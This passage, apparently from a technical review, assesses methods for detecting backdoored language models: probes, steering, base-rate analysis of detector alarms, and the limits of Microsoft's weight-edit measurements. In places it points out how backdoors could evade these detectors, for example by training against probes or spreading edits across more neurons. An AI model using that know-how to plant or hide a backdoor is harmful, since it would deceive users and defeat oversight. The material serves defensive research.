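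Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find what triggers it. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes and steering

Some of the highest scores are for flagging triggered inputs at run time. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activity, to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites scores above 99 per cent, even for probes built from generic examples with no information about the trigger. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random ordinary one. The paper also warns that the probes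 may not work on other model families, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether the same directions in a model's internal activity could switch off a backdoor. The tests covered 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters and used steering, which means pushing the internal activity along a chosen direction. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's work did no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user normally doesn't know the trigger. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

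This is not evidence that the probes fail as detectors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the behaviour. A defender who can flag a triggered input may therefore have to block the model's answer, because suppressing the feature used to flag the input may not correct the answer.

### What an alarm is worth

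An advantage of 0.82 doesn't mean that a flagged model is probably backdoored. That also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and one in a thousand has a backdoor of the kind that Microsoft's five measurements detect. The detector flags about 91 of the 100 backdoored models, but also about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model is backdoored is therefore

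91 / (91 + 9,670) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

A model that passes has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of being backdoored, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

When backdoors are rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the advantage:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Advantage | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.82 | 0.9% |
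| One-page summary of the weight change | 85.1% | 2.2% | 0.83 | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra audit | 72.8% | 1.0% | 0.72 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audit | 56.1% | 1.9% | 0.54 | 2.8% |

As evidence of a trigger, an alarm from Astra is more than seven times as strong as one from the five measurements, although Astra's advantage is smaller. But Astra's false alarm rate is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean models. The true rate could plausibly be 5 per cent, which would lower the probability that a flagged model has a trigger from 7 to 1.4 per cent.

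The trigger-reconstruction scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to rule out a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. If one model in a thousand is backdoored, a detector that catches 91 per cent of backdoors needs a false alarm rate below about 0.09 per cent for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's rate is that low would take about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

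The assumed rate of one in a thousand is only an illustration. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique behind its edited models, so such backdoors may be much rarer. But if a buyer already has reason to suspect a supplier, and the chance of a backdoor was one in ten before the test, an alarm from the five measurements raises it to about one in two. An alarm can also justify a check that takes more work, such as obtaining the original weights and comparing them.

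### Five questions about a detection claim

These questions help to establish what a test result says about other backdoors, and whether a hardness theorem has any bearing on it.

1. Which two distributions did the test compare? A detector may do well only because it had a clean model for comparison. In earlier experiments that Bulut describes, a language model picked the backdoored model from a pair in 17 of 17 cases, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged each model alone. Results may also not carry over to another collection of models. Two published detectors did worse on the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned than in their original papers.
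2. Who chose the trigger? If the researchers chose a fixed phrase, a high detection rate may say little about triggers that depend on meaning or tone.
3. Did the tamperer know the detector? Neither Bulut nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an attacker who was trying to evade their method. Such a test gives a detection rate for careless attackers, and the rate may fall once the detector is public.
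4. How does the advantage change with model size? A result at one size can't confirm or contradict a theorem about ever larger networks. The trigger-reconstruction scanner caught 5 of 6 fixed-phrase models with 270 million parameters, 10 of 12 with 8 billion and 3 of 3 with 14 billion. These numbers show no clear trend, but they are small and the models differ in more than size.
5. Is the test a low-degree statistic that a known bound covers? If it is, the bound predicts how the test will do on the distributions in the theorem, without any experiment. The prediction doesn't extend to other distributions.

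### The questions applied to Microsoft's five measurements

The test compared edited copies of three base models with a varied set of public models. Each combination of base model and trigger type had 19 edited versions, most of which differed only in the settings of the same editing method. The researchers split the models into training and test sets at random, so the detector was trained on close relatives of nearly every edited model in the test set. It may also have learned partly to recognise the three base models, since every edited copy came from one of them. Leaving one base model and its edited copies out of training, then testing on those copies, would check for both problems.

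Even if all the test models were independent, 3 false alarms among 31 clean models would be consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 26 per cent. Clean models also contain natural oddities, and in an exploratory audit Claude Opus 5 mistook one of them, a common quirk in how a model distributes its attention, for tampering.

The researchers chose the triggers, which were either phrases in the user's request or text that the model read while working. Their choice matters less here than it would for a scanner that searches for the trigger itself, because the five measurements are used to find the neurons that respond to the trigger, whatever it is.

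The edits weren't designed to evade the detector. The people who built the detector knew how the edits worked, and three of the five measurements depend on that knowledge. *Lazare, veni foras* proves that, under certain conditions, the product of each edited neuron's three list lengths must be large. The guarantee requires one edited neuron for each token of the attacker's output, and a minimum strength for their combined effect. If the edit uses more neurons, the guaranteed size of the largest product shrinks. The theorem therefore offers less protection against such edits, though the detector might still catch them. The paper lists tests on other kinds of edit as future work.

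The rates of 91.4 and 9.7 per cent combine results from three base models, with about 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage rises or falls with size. Even separate rates for each model would be hard to interpret, because the models differ in design as well as size.

The measurements are close to low-degree statistics. The squared length of a list of weights is a polynomial of degree 2, and the product of three squared lengths has degree 6. Looking for the most extreme neuron raises the degree to a multiple of the logarithm of the number of neurons, as in diagonal thresholding. Rankings aren't polynomials, but a threshold on length can mostly replace them. A lower bound for polynomials of degree slightly above that logarithm would therefore predict that such measurements fail to find a weak sparse spike in a layer of random weights.

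The earlier ReLU layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons shows why. A neuron's squared length there is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and by chance the largest squared length in the layer typically exceeds the average by roughly 300. A spike of strength 0.36 adds only 0.36 to a neuron's squared length on average, so looking for unusually long neurons won't reveal it. Microsoft's edited neurons are detectable because each one stands out on its own. No known low-degree bound covers that case, because the null distribution of trained networks is unknown.
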